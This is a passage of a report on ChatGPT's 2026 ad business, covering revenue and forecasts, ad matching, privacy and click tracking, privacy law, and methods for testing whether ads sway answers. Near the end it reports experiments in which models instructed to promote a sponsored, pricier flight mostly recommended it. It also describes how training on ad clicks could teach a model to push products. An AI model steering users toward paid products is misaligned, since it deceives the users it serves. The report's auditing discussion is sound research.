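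Subscriptions also bring in far more per person. At the US price, a Go subscriber pays $96 a year, while ads, at an annual pace of $2 billion, bring in about $2 per weekly user. Another 21 million Go subscribers, about 2% of weekly users, would bring in as much as the whole ad business. If one Plus subscriber decides the free plan is good enough, OpenAI loses $240 a year, as much as ads bring in from 120 average users.

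### How fast ad revenue has grown

Apart from the Cyber Monday spike, OpenAI has given the size of its ad business at three points in 2026:

| Date | Annualized revenue | Revenue per day | Countries with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | $100 million | $274,000 | 1 |
| August 31 | $1 billion | $2.7 million | Over 40 |
| Before the late-November holidays | About $2 billion | $5.5 million | 83 or 89 (in October) |

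From March to August, the run rate doubled about every seven weeks. The next doubling took about three months, but the run rate grew faster in dollars, rising by roughly $330 million a month, compared with roughly $170 million a month before.

These dates are approximate. OpenAI said it had reached $1 billion in less than 200 days, but August 31 was 203 days after the launch, so the business must have passed that mark by August 27. OpenAI may also have used periods of different lengths to calculate the three figures. According to Rijo, Digiday derived the August figure by multiplying monthly revenue of about $83 million by 12. That would suggest a one-month period, but the $83 million could itself have come from dividing $1 billion by 12, and neither OpenAI nor Dugan published a monthly figure.

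### From one country to more than 80

When Dugan started at OpenAI in early April, ads ran only in the United States. By August 11, they had started in at least eight other countries. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI counted more than 40 countries in total, and on September 24 it listed 63.

Reports of the next expansion are inconsistent. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was adding 26 countries, for a total of 83. Adding 26 to the 63 on the September list would give 89, so six of the 26 may already have been on that list. EconoTimes reported a total of 89 but dated it to August, which conflicts with OpenAI's own count at the time.

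The number of countries is a poor guide to revenue, because one large, rich market can bring in more than dozens of small ones. OpenAI said in August that advertisers outside the United States accounted for a growing share of revenue, but it did not give the share. That share is based on where advertisers are located, so it would include a Canadian hotel's spending on ads shown only to Americans.

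### What the ads earned in 2026

OpenAI has not published its total ad revenue for 2026, but the three run rates allow an estimate. This version again assumes steady growth in dollars between the known points, with the pace staying at $2 billion through December:

| Period | Annualized revenue | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | Rises from zero to $100 million | $6 million |
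| March 26 to August 31 | Rises to $1 billion | $240 million |
| August 31 to November 30 | Rises to $2 billion | $370 million |
| December | Stays at $2 billion | $170 million |
| Total | | About $790 million |

The total falls to about $700 million if revenue grew by a constant percentage instead of a constant dollar amount, because more of the growth then came late in each period. It rises to about $870 million if sales throughout December matched Cyber Monday's. The likely range is $700 million to $900 million, provided OpenAI's run rates are sound. AdClarity's outside estimate for October is a little more than half of what this calculation assumes for that month.

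Ad revenue for 2026 will be $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, about a third of the $2.5 billion forecast that Axios reported in April. The Information put the forecast at $2.4 billion. To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI would have to sell about $1.9 billion of ads in December alone, roughly 11 times its pace before the holidays.

Axios and The Information both describe the forecast as revenue for the year. Digiday described it as $2 billion in advertising "by the end of 2026", which OpenAI met in November if Digiday meant a run rate.

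The ads did start late for a full-year target. Small businesses could not easily buy them until May, and the ads reached most of the countries after mid-August. By the estimate above, OpenAI earned more than two-thirds of the year's ad revenue in the last four months of the year. But OpenAI made the forecast after the test had begun and presumably knew that the rollout would be gradual.

### The targets for 2027 and 2030

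The target for 2027 is $11 billion. If the run rate keeps doubling every three months from the end of November, ads will earn about $14 billion in 2027, more than the target. If it keeps rising by $1 billion every three months, they will earn about $4.3 billion. Both projections fit the growth since August equally well, but the slowdown from doubling every seven weeks to every three months makes the higher one less likely.

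OpenAI forecast that ads would bring in $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios, or $102 billion, according to The Information. Either figure would be more than a third of the $284 billion in total revenue it forecast for that year. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) had reported a similar total in February.

The $100 billion ad forecast assumes that 2.75 billion people will use OpenAI's products each week by 2030. OpenAI would have to earn about $36 a year from each, 18 times the current $2. At a CPM of $25, that would take an average of about four ads a day per weekly user, counting people who open ChatGPT only once a week. At the original $60, it would take between one and two. This is why Stan saw the fall in prices as a problem for the $100 billion goal. Stan also saw a problem in the decisions by Google and Anthropic to keep their chatbots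 free of ads.

According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's ad strategy faces a major reality check*, eMarketer expects OpenAI's US ad revenue to fall 90% short of the company's five-year target. If that target is the worldwide $100 billion, the forecast implies about $10 billion from the United States. eMarketer did not forecast worldwide revenue, so the total shortfall could be smaller than 90%.

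eMarketer also predicted that ads in standalone chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, would earn less than $1 billion in 2026. ChatGPT alone may earn close to that, an estimated $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, but this estimate is worldwide and eMarketer's may cover only the United States.

Digiday also cited projections from Enders Analysis, a media research firm, of $25 billion in about two years, $53 billion in 2029 and $102 billion in 2030. These match OpenAI's own figures, so Enders was probably charting the company's plan rather than making an independent forecast. Digiday noted that ChatGPT use was not yet growing fast enough to match such ambitions.

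The Information asked how anyone could take forecasts as far out as 2030 seriously, and recalled the skeptic Jim Chanos's suggestion that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses". OpenAI has since raised its forecast of total revenue in 2026 by about 16%, to $35 billion, and now expects about $105 billion in 2027, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. The summary does not mention a new ad target. If the $11 billion target still stands, ads would have to grow from about 2% of OpenAI's revenue in 2026 to about 10% in 2027.

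### How many ads it would take

Ads could pay for free ChatGPT in a narrow sense or a broad one. The narrow sense covers the running cost, which is the computing needed to answer free users' questions. The broad sense also covers the research, data centers and other spending that make OpenAI unprofitable. This table compares them, using 1 billion weekly users and a CPM of $25:

| What the ads would cover | Revenue needed per user each year | Ads shown to each user |
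|---|---|---|
| Current pace of $2 billion | $2 | One every four or five days |
| Running cost, low estimate | $3 | One every three days |
| Running cost, high estimate | $9 | One a day |
| Operating loss at its third-quarter rate | $54 | Six a day |

At the pace before the holidays, ads covered between a fifth and two-thirds of the estimated running cost. They could plausibly cover all of it, because one ad a day is much less than people see on Instagram, and revenue per user would have to rise to at most four and a half times its current level. The main doubt is whether the price would fall, because many of the additional ads would go to people in countries where advertisers pay less than $25.

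The last row is much less plausible. It assumes that OpenAI's costs stay the same, and the six ads a day would come on top of those OpenAI already shows.

Running costs are only part of what OpenAI spends. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025 and bring in $13 billion in sales. If computing cost about $9 billion, it made up roughly two-fifths of total spending, and serving free users accounted for only part of that computing cost.

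The two kinds of cost are hard to separate completely. OpenAI can use the same chips to answer free users' questions in the afternoon and train a new model at night. It would also need research even if it cared only about free users, because many of them would leave if rivals had much better models. But most of its planned data centers are for growth, and ads could cover the cost of today's free use without paying for those data centers.

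### Ads beside OpenAI's revenue and losses

A $2 billion run rate from ads is about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate of roughly $50 billion. For all of 2026, estimated ad revenue is $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, or 2% to 2.6% of the projected $35 billion total.

The total run rate stayed flat at "roughly $50 billion" in October and November while ad revenue grew quickly. If ads followed the straight line used above, the ad run rate rose by about $700 million in those two months. That would have added only 1.4% to the total, too little to show in a rounded figure.

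The losses are larger still. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast. Cash burn is the money a company pays out minus the money it takes in, so this figure already counts ad revenue. It averages about $123 million a day, enough to use up all of 2026's ad revenue in about a week.

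In February, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, according to 杨, so its estimate has risen by $20 billion. The $2.5 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI targeted would have covered only an eighth of that increase.

Accounting losses show a similar gap. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating costs were therefore about $23.5 billion, including stock-based pay, which doesn't use cash. Ads probably brought in about $240 million in the quarter, or 1% of those costs.

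Most of the cash goes to things other than answering free users' questions. 杨 attributes the burn mainly to huge computing contracts and to developing hardware, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI expected its computing deals to cost about $750 billion through 2030. It would still owe much of that money if it closed the free plan.

### Whether the money widens access

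ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it had ads, so ads did not create free access. When OpenAI expanded ads to more than 80 countries, it showed them to people who could already use the free version. Ad revenue would widen access only if OpenAI used it to give free users more than they would otherwise have had, such as higher message limits or better models.

OpenAI's wording has become more modest on this point. In January it promised fewer usage limits. In August it said an ad-supported free tier "helps keep" ChatGPT available to more than 1 billion people each week, and did not say that ads had let it raise any limits. Keeping a free service running is still a benefit, but it is hard to test whether ads do this because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without them.

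Free users who turn off ads get fewer messages a day, which is the one direct link between ads and access. Ads may pay for the extra messages, or OpenAI may have cut the allowance of people who refuse them. Comparing free users' limits before February 2026 with the current limits for users with and without ads would help settle the question, but not completely, because computing gets cheaper over time and OpenAI might have raised the limits anyway.

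Ad revenue also goes into the same budget as OpenAI's other revenue. If OpenAI earns another $1 billion from ads and spends another $1 billion on training, it can say that ads support free users, and a critic can use the same accounts to say that they support training. The Information wrote that the ads were meant to help cover OpenAI's AI costs, which is a broader purpose than paying for free access.

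### A second income or a way to close the gap

Ads could be a useful second income for OpenAI even if they do not make it profitable, because they earn money from people who would otherwise bring in none. OpenAI calls advertising "one pillar" of its business, alongside subscriptions, enterprise products and its API, and a spokesperson told Forlini that it was "scaling rapidly".

Ad revenue is unusually valuable because OpenAI has to answer free users' questions whether or not it shows them ads. Most of each additional ad dollar therefore reduces its losses. A dollar from the API reduces them less, since OpenAI must pay for the computing the customer uses. If that computing hypothetically cost 50 cents per dollar of sales, $2 billion from ads would reduce losses as much as $4 billion from the API, before the cost of running the ad business.

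OpenAI also has time to build up its ad business. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last about three years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2027, $40 billion a year.

Skeptics make a strong argument about the size of the gap. Even if ads had met their 2026 target, OpenAI would still have burned more than $40 billion in cash. There are also other ways to pay for a chatbot. Anthropic promised in February to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. In the third quarter it had revenue of nearly $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to 杨. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI supports unusually many free users, but it suggests that selling to businesses could help OpenAI's finances more than ads can in the next few years.

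The two views conflict most over OpenAI's long-term plan, because that plan may already include the ad revenue. The yearly ad targets Axios reported add up to $191.5 billion from 2026 to 2030. A July presentation from OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the same five years, according to Dina. If that presentation still assumed the ad revenue forecast in April, OpenAI would need the $278 billion even if ads met their targets. In that case, if ads brought in only a tenth of their targets and OpenAI did not cut its spending, the shortfall would grow to about $450 billion.

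## How ads are matched to conversations, and what stays private

To come near its forecasts, OpenAI has to earn several times more from each user. Better matching helps because people click on relevant ads more often. ChatGPT has an unusual advantage in matching because people tell it what they want in whole sentences and often explain why. That detail also makes its ads a bigger privacy question than banner ads on a news site.

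OpenAI described the ad system in a post on October 21, 2026, listed on its *Engineering* page as "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarized the design a day later.

### One request through the ad system

Suppose a parent writes, "We're taking the kids camping in Scotland in October, and last year we woke up in a puddle. What should we do differently?" Based on EconoTimes's description of the process, ChatGPT would answer, and a separate system would look for an ad.

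The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, perhaps "waterproof family tent", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning, so two texts about similar things get similar lists even if they share no words. The parent never typed "tent", but an embedding of the request should still be close to that of a tent ad. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. With three invented numbers each, the comparison looks like this:

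| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's request | (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| Tent ad | (0.7, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.99 |
| Mortgage ad | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.31 |

The last column uses cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and divides by the product of the two lists' magnitudes. OpenAI may use a different measure.

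Comparing every request with every ad would be slow, so the system uses approximate-neighbor indexes. These find close matches without checking every ad, but they can miss the closest one.

A language model then reads the chat and nominates ads. OpenAI post-trained this model, meaning it trained an existing model further for this task. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) describes it as interpreting "multi-turn intent", or what a person wants over several messages. If the parent adds that a sister is lending them a good tent, a search based on the first message will still find tents, but the model can nominate sleeping mats instead.

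Each candidate ad then has to pass checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, keep campaigns within their budgets and remove duplicates. For example, these filters would exclude a shop that advertises only in Canada if the user is elsewhere. An auction, not the language model, picks the winner and sets the price. In a final check, the system can still hold back an ad that it classifies as inappropriate or that arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction for the ad.

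Advertisers influence the match through their ad's text, its landing page (the page a click opens) and "context hints", which are descriptions of conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI tells them that these hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in any given conversation. For example, a tent shop can write "family camping in wet weather", but it can't buy a place in every chat that contains the word "tent".

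To enforce the rule against ads near sensitive subjects, software has to analyze the sensitive chats too. For example, it has to process a chat about depression to recognize that no ad belongs there. ShiftArray, a website that described the ad system in April 2026, assumed that a safety check comes before the search for ads. OpenAI's October design also includes a check at the end. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* describes guardrails that assess whether each conversation is suitable for advertising.

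### What data OpenAI uses, and what users can switch off

At launch, OpenAI listed three things that it matches with ads: the topic of the current conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. ShiftArray's summary of the help pages adds memory, the facts about a user that ChatGPT keeps from one chat to the next. The personalization setting controls most of this:

| Data | Used with personalization on | Used with personalization off |
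|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | Yes | No |
| Past reactions to ads | Yes | No |

Users can also reset their ad data or clear their chat history, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. A reset is useful for someone who spent a month shopping for a cot and no longer wants to see ads for baby products. But while personalization stays on, new chats and clicks can build up a new record.

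ChatGPT uses the current chat to match ads regardless of the user's personalization settings. Free users can prevent this only by turning off ads altogether, an option Go subscribers don't have.

*ChatGPT Shows Ads* also names location as an input, and Leary shows in *OpenAI Ads Setup & Conversion Tracking* that advertisers can list places to include or exclude. Restricting an ad to Denver requires some idea of which users are there, so turning off personalization probably doesn't stop OpenAI from using location.

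OpenAI has been vague about how it uses past chats. Its help page for advertisers now refers to "select signals from a user's broader ChatGPT experience", which could mean a few general interests or a detailed profile. Someone who discusses a divorce in March and asks about sofas in June can't tell from that phrase or the launch wording whether the March chat helped choose the June ad.

The same uncertainty applies to health. OpenAI promised in January that ads would not "appear near" sensitive subjects, but this does not rule out using a sensitive chat to choose an ad shown elsewhere. The launch wording on past chats made no exception for sensitive ones, although the phrase "select signals" could allow one.

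### Three meanings of "private"

When OpenAI says that conversations stay private, a user could take it to mean any of these:

- Advertisers cannot read the chats.
- OpenAI does not use the chats for advertising.
- Advertisers cannot work out anything about a chat.

OpenAI's launch post, quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026), said that advertisers have no access to chats, chat history, memories or personal details. They receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of views or clicks. In May, when it introduced more detailed measurement, OpenAI repeated that it would not share conversations with advertisers.

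The way OpenAI sells ads makes this promise easier to keep because it doesn't require OpenAI to send chats to anyone. OpenAI does not use real-time bidding, in which a site sends outside companies information about the page and the visitor. Even under the November deals with Magnite and PubMatic, advertisers use those companies' software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, while OpenAI's system stays in control, according to The Information.

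OpenAI does not claim the second meaning, since it uses chats to choose ads. Battelle summed up its position as a promise not to sell users' data, but to "lease it in aggregate and target you personally". "Lease" is not quite accurate, because advertisers never hold the data. They pay OpenAI to use it on their behalf. But Battelle is right that a company can make money from users' conversations without giving them to advertisers.

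OpenAI's assurances cover what it gives to advertisers, but someone who clicks on an ad could still reveal something about the chat.

### What a click gives away

Imagine that 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about renting storage space, 50 of them because a relationship has ended. A storage company writes an ad for couples dividing up a home and gives it a matching context hint and its own landing page. The system shows this ad to 30 of the 50, and to 19 of the other 950 by mistake. If both groups are equally likely to click, the chance that a person who clicks is going through a separation is:

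30 ÷ (30 + 19) = 61%

Without the ad, the company could only have guessed that 50 of these 1,000 people (5%) were separating. Now it can make a much better guess about each visitor without reading any chats. If a visitor reserves a unit, the company can link that guess to their name and email address.

The company can tell from the web address which ad the visitor clicked. Leary's guide lists labels that OpenAI can fill in on each click, including the numbers of the campaign, the ad group and the ad. An advertiser can also add its own fixed label to the address, such as "separation". This is consistent with OpenAI's promise to report only aggregate figures, because the individual information comes through the visitor's browser, not OpenAI's report.

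A click reveals less about a person when ads are poorly matched to chats. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that some ads were appearing in unrelated chats. If the storage ad reached 190 of the other 950 people instead of 19, 14% of clicks would come from people who were separating (30 ÷ 220). But OpenAI is trying to make its ads more relevant, and as it succeeds, a click on a narrow ad will reveal more.

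The danger is limited because a person who sees the ad and doesn't click is only counted in a total. The company also can't confirm its guess from the chat or be sure that OpenAI followed its hint. OpenAI tries to keep ads away from health and politics, where a correct guess could do the most harm. But a person asking about storage could still mention other private matters, such as a separation, a job loss or moving out of a parent's home.

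Clicks on search ads have always been able to reveal private details to advertisers. If someone searches for "storage after divorce" and clicks on a matching ad, the advertiser can guess that they are divorcing. But the searcher typed those words to find a company, while a ChatGPT user might mention a separation only to explain a question about packing boxes, and the ad system could still use it.

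### How OpenAI follows a click to a purchase

After a user clicks on an ad, the shop can also send information to OpenAI. The process starts with a click token, an identifier that OpenAI calls "oppref" and adds to the web address on each click. Branch, a measurement company that works with OpenAI, describes the token as "privacy-preserving" in its documentation. Branch's sample token begins like one in Fernet, a standard encryption format, which suggests that the shop can't read the contents. OpenAI can still use the token to recognize the click.

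If the shop has installed OpenAI's pixel, the code can save the token in a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, according to *ChatGPT Cookies* by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services. The pixel then reports what the visitor does. *ChatGPT Cookies* lists the events the pixel supports, such as viewing a page, starting a checkout, placing an order, beginning a free trial and scheduling an appointment. OpenAI's developer page, *Ads*, confirms that businesses can also define their own.

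Before the pixel's release, Digiday found evidence of it in code from someone with access, and noted that the method would be familiar to Meta and Google advertisers.

In the storage example, OpenAI learns through these steps that a click in a chat about dividing up a home led to a reservation. The promise to keep conversations private from advertisers doesn't cover this, because the advertiser is giving information to OpenAI. An "appointment scheduled" event from a divorce lawyer could be more revealing than the chat before it, since many people ask about divorce and never hire a lawyer.

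OpenAI also uses these reports to improve its matching. When it introduced the pixel and the Conversions API in May, it said conversion signals would help it show more relevant ads. Some of what a person does on other companies' websites can therefore affect which ads appear in ChatGPT.

Blocking cookies only partly protects users, because the Conversions API doesn't depend on the browser. When Branch has recorded a user's click, it adds the click token to every event it sends through the API for that user. Branch also matches clicks with purchases or app installs through its own "Persona graph", without relying on OpenAI's token. OpenAI's personalization setting doesn't control the records that a shop or measurement company keeps.

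By October, OpenAI supported at least ten companies that track which ads lead to sales. It had also connected its system to Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp, whose software helps businesses send customer data from their records. These links don't give the companies access to chats, but they increase the number of businesses that may know a particular customer came from a ChatGPT ad.

A user interested in an advertised product can avoid the token by searching for the shop in a new tab. The shop will then see an ordinary visit, though it may recognize the customer in other ways.

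### What privacy law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data includes online identifiers that can be linked to a person, so a click token that OpenAI can connect to an account almost certainly qualifies. The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. Ad measurement does not meet this exception, so a European shop that uses the pixel's cookie should normally ask visitors for consent first.

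Using past chats to choose ads needs its own legal basis. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta on a similar question, holding that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect the company to process their data for personalized ads without consent. The court also said that users must be able to refuse without giving up the service entirely, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version if necessary.

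OpenAI's personalization setting fits the second part of that ruling fairly well, because a free user can turn it off and keep using ChatGPT. Whether it fits the first part depends on the default setting. The court decided in 2019, in a case about cookies, that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. If OpenAI turned personalization on by default and relied on users to turn it off, it would have difficulty arguing that they had agreed.

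Analyzing the current chat to choose an ad means processing personal data, because one person wrote the chat, often with personal details. Advertisers often call ads matched to a web page "contextual" and treat them as more private than profiling, but that kind of page is the same for every reader. The GDPR is stricter about data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which a company generally needs explicit consent to use for advertising. People mention such things in chats about other subjects, as when someone asks for recipes that suit both Ramadan and diabetes.

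When OpenAI opened self-serve ad sales to European businesses on August 31, it said that its use of broader ChatGPT context depends on the user's country and settings. This lets OpenAI use less data where the law is stricter, but two people with the same chats may not get the same protection.

The United States has no general federal privacy law that requires consent for this kind of targeting. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act against OpenAI if the company promised not to share chats with advertisers and then did. OpenAI would not break that promise by openly using the chats to choose ads itself. California residents can tell a business not to share their data for advertising based on their activity across different companies. That right could apply when a shop sends purchase data to OpenAI to improve later ads. It is unlikely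 to apply to ads that OpenAI chooses from a person's own ChatGPT conversations, because only one company is involved.

### What the critics expect

In January 2026, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights criticized the ads in a piece subtitled "Trading Human Rights for Ad Dollars". Citing Wired, it granted that advertisers would see only aggregate results, but it doubted that OpenAI could reliably recognize sensitive conversations. Someone who writes that they can't sleep and no longer enjoy anything may be describing depression, but a system could treat the message as a question about sleep and show a mattress ad. If the person clicked, the mattress company would learn little about their mental health, because most people who want a mattress are not depressed, but OpenAI would still have used a health conversation to sell an ad.

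OpenAI has answered privacy concerns mainly by repeating its principles. Axios reported that Asad Awan told reporters in May that the company holds itself to a high bar on user privacy. OpenAI has also given users real controls and designed a system that can match ads without showing chats to bidders. Outsiders can check parts of this, such as which labels appear in a web address after a click. They can't see which past chats contributed to an ad, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it uses those chats.

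Battelle was more worried about what OpenAI would do later. He pointed to a line in OpenAI's launch post reserving the right to add new formats and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT". He expected a simple ad box to grow into something that would "make Instagram look tame".

Seven months later, in September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of one of those new ways, Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. A storage company's agent, for example, could ask why someone needs a unit, so the company would no longer have to guess. Users could tell the advertiser's agent the same things they tell ChatGPT, even if the promise that advertisers can't read their chats with ChatGPT remained true.

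## Whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers

Anyone who talks to a Sponsored Agent should expect it to favor the business that pays for it. ChatGPT's own replies are supposed to be different. In January 2026 OpenAI told users they needed to trust that responses are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising". That promise of answer independence could mean three things:

- Blind answering: the model that writes the answer does not see the ads.
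- Clean training: OpenAI does not use ad results, such as clicks and purchases, to train that model.
- Product neutrality: the wish for ad revenue does not affect how OpenAI designs ChatGPT.

OpenAI could keep its promise in the sense that ChatGPT never sees an ad, yet still let advertising change its advice. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prefer answers that led to purchases, the model might learn to recommend a new tent to the parent from the last section, whose family woke up in a puddle while camping, when pitching the old one on higher ground would do.

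| Claim | What OpenAI has said | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind answering | Stated directly, several times | Answers to the same questions with and without a paying advertiser |
| Clean training | Not mentioned in its ad principles | Records of what OpenAI rewards in training |
| Product neutrality | Only narrower promises, such as not optimizing for time spent | Records of decisions where ad revenue and users' interests conflicted |

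### What OpenAI says about the separation

On OpenAI's podcast, Asad Awan said ads are visually and technically separate from answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. He said the model has no information that an ad is present unless the user asks about the ad.

According to the October engineering account, as reported by EconoTimes, the ad services, models and code are separate from the system that writes replies, so a delay or outage on the ad side does not hold up an answer. If ChatGPT can finish a reply while the ad service is down, the reply can't depend on an ad chosen for that conversation. This separation would not prevent OpenAI from giving the model a standing list of advertisers to favor, though nothing suggests that it does.

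The user can end the separation by using the "Ask ChatGPT" button to show the model an ad. This is reasonable, since the model has to read the ad to answer questions about it. But a language model normally processes the whole conversation before each reply, so the advertiser's text could also affect later answers in the same chat. For example, if someone asks whether an advertised tent is waterproof and then asks which tent to buy, the model has already seen the ad when it answers the second question.

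A reader could also take the neutral introduction in the sponsored box for ChatGPT's opinion, although a different model writes it.

### Why separate systems don't settle the question of training

In May Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT, according to Axios. He could have meant that OpenAI keeps ad results out of the model's training, which would cover the second claim, or only that the model doesn't see ads when it replies.

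Two OpenAI posts also don't rule out using ad data to train the model that answers users. In its launch post, OpenAI said it would use early ad performance and feedback to make ads more relevant, while keeping ads and answers clearly separate. When it added conversion tracking, OpenAI wrote that stronger signals would help it build systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". Both passages concern the system that picks ads.

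Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding responses that people seem to like. An ad click can suggest that a user is satisfied, so a team might include clicks in a general measure of conversation quality without intending to promote products. Training would then reward the kinds of answers that tend to come before clicks. The model might mention products more often, or end advice about a leaking tent by offering to compare new tents.

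Ads could also influence the model through users' chats. OpenAI may train on chats from its consumer plans unless the user opts out. If an ad makes thousands of people ask ChatGPT about a tent brand, the brand will appear more often in those chats. The effect is probably small, and OpenAI could filter it out, but separating the ad code from the answering code would not remove it.

Outsiders can't detect this kind of influence by comparing answers with ads on and off, because a habit learned in training would affect both sets. Paying for Plus might not help either, if subscribers use the same model. A researcher could ask successive versions of ChatGPT the same questions and see whether product recommendations increase more in subjects where OpenAI allows ads than in those where it doesn't. Even then, the increase might only mean that OpenAI had improved its shopping advice. An independent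 auditor with access to the training data and rewards would provide much better evidence. Before the ads began, the NYU Stern Center asked how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if it was trained to earn ad revenue.

### How to test for a paid answer

It is easier to test whether ChatGPT's answers are blind to advertising. A researcher can ask the same questions when a company is advertising and when it isn't, and count how often ChatGPT recommends that company's product. The main difficulty is that ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when the advertising stays the same.

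Suppose ChatGPT recommends a tent maker in 20% of its answers about family tents. A researcher asks ten times before the company starts advertising and gets two recommendations, then asks ten times afterwards and gets four. The count would rise by at least two about one time in five even if the 20% rate hadn't changed, so the doubling could be chance.

A better test would work like this:

1. The tent maker agrees to switch its campaign on and off on days chosen at random, so that other changes, such as a new version of ChatGPT, don't all fall on one side.
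2. The researcher asks a fixed set of questions in fresh chats, on accounts with no saved memories, and records every answer.
3. The researcher compares answers from different days without the campaign, to find out how much they vary on their own.
4. The researcher compares the days with the campaign to the days without it.

Suppose the tent maker appears in 220 of 1,100 answers (20%) without the campaign and 275 of 1,100 (25%) with it. The researcher can check whether chance could explain the gap with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "campaign" and "no campaign" among the 2,200 answers many times. Only about five shuffles in a thousand would produce a gap at least this large, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. This test treats every answer as independent. If answers from the same day resemble one another, the researcher should shuffle whole days instead, and will need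 more days of data.

*Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tools that serve ads to AI agents. It uses a similar design, with repeated measurements, comparisons between control runs and a permutation test. It does not test ChatGPT's ads, but its method would suit them.

The more answers the researcher collects, the smaller the effect the test can detect. With 1,100 answers on each side, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% with the same reliability would take about 26,000 on each side. A small test that finds nothing would therefore rule out strong favoritism but not slight favoritism, which could still be worth a lot to an advertiser across millions of chats.

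Simply comparing answers that came with an ad to answers that didn't would be misleading. A chat that is already about buying a tent is more likely to get a tent ad, so the ad and a tent recommendation would appear together even if neither influenced the other.

OpenAI keeps Temporary Chats free of ads, but comparing them with ordinary chats may not isolate the effect of ads, because the two may also differ in what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Turning off ads on a free account also changes the message limit and the available tools. The API is the cheapest way to collect thousands of answers, but it does not behave like the app.

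### What audits of ChatGPT have measured

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), the closest audit to the test described above, shows the size of that last problem. It evaluated 1,536 responses from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews to shopping questions, with the ChatGPT and Gemini responses collected through both the app and the API. On average, only 12.0% of the web domains ChatGPT displayed as sources appeared in both its app and its API, so a test of ads has to use the app.

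They also found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request, so a test has to allow for that variation. A rival chatbot would make a poor control, because ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of their source domains on average for the same question, and none in 76.7% of comparisons.

The audit measured what the chatbots recommended, not whether advertisers' money had changed it. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as the "If I had to buy just ONE" in the audit's title, in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A user who gets one personal pick may buy it without comparing alternatives, so a small bias in ChatGPT's picks could affect more sales than the same bias in a list.

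*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Knowing who gets an ad helps in judging fairness, but it doesn't show whether the answer above the ad would have been different without it.

### When the model has a commercial instruction

Experiments on other systems show what could happen without the separation. Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models to favor a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment and reported that most of the models recommended the sponsored flight. The experiments did not test ChatGPT's ads, and OpenAI says it gives the answering model no such nudge. But they suggest that a model will often favor the company's interest over the user's when instructed to, so users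 are protected more by OpenAI's decision not to give such instructions than by the model itself.

*Just Ask for a Table* also found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (short pieces of text) asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A flight that costs twice as much is hard to recommend once the prices are side by side. A table would probably help less where quality is harder to compare than price, or if the model left out the best option.

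### Research on ads inside the answer

ChatGPT shows ads in a separate box, but many researchers are studying a design that puts sponsored content within the answer itself. The ad could be a labeled paragraph between two pieces of advice or a brand name worked into a sentence.

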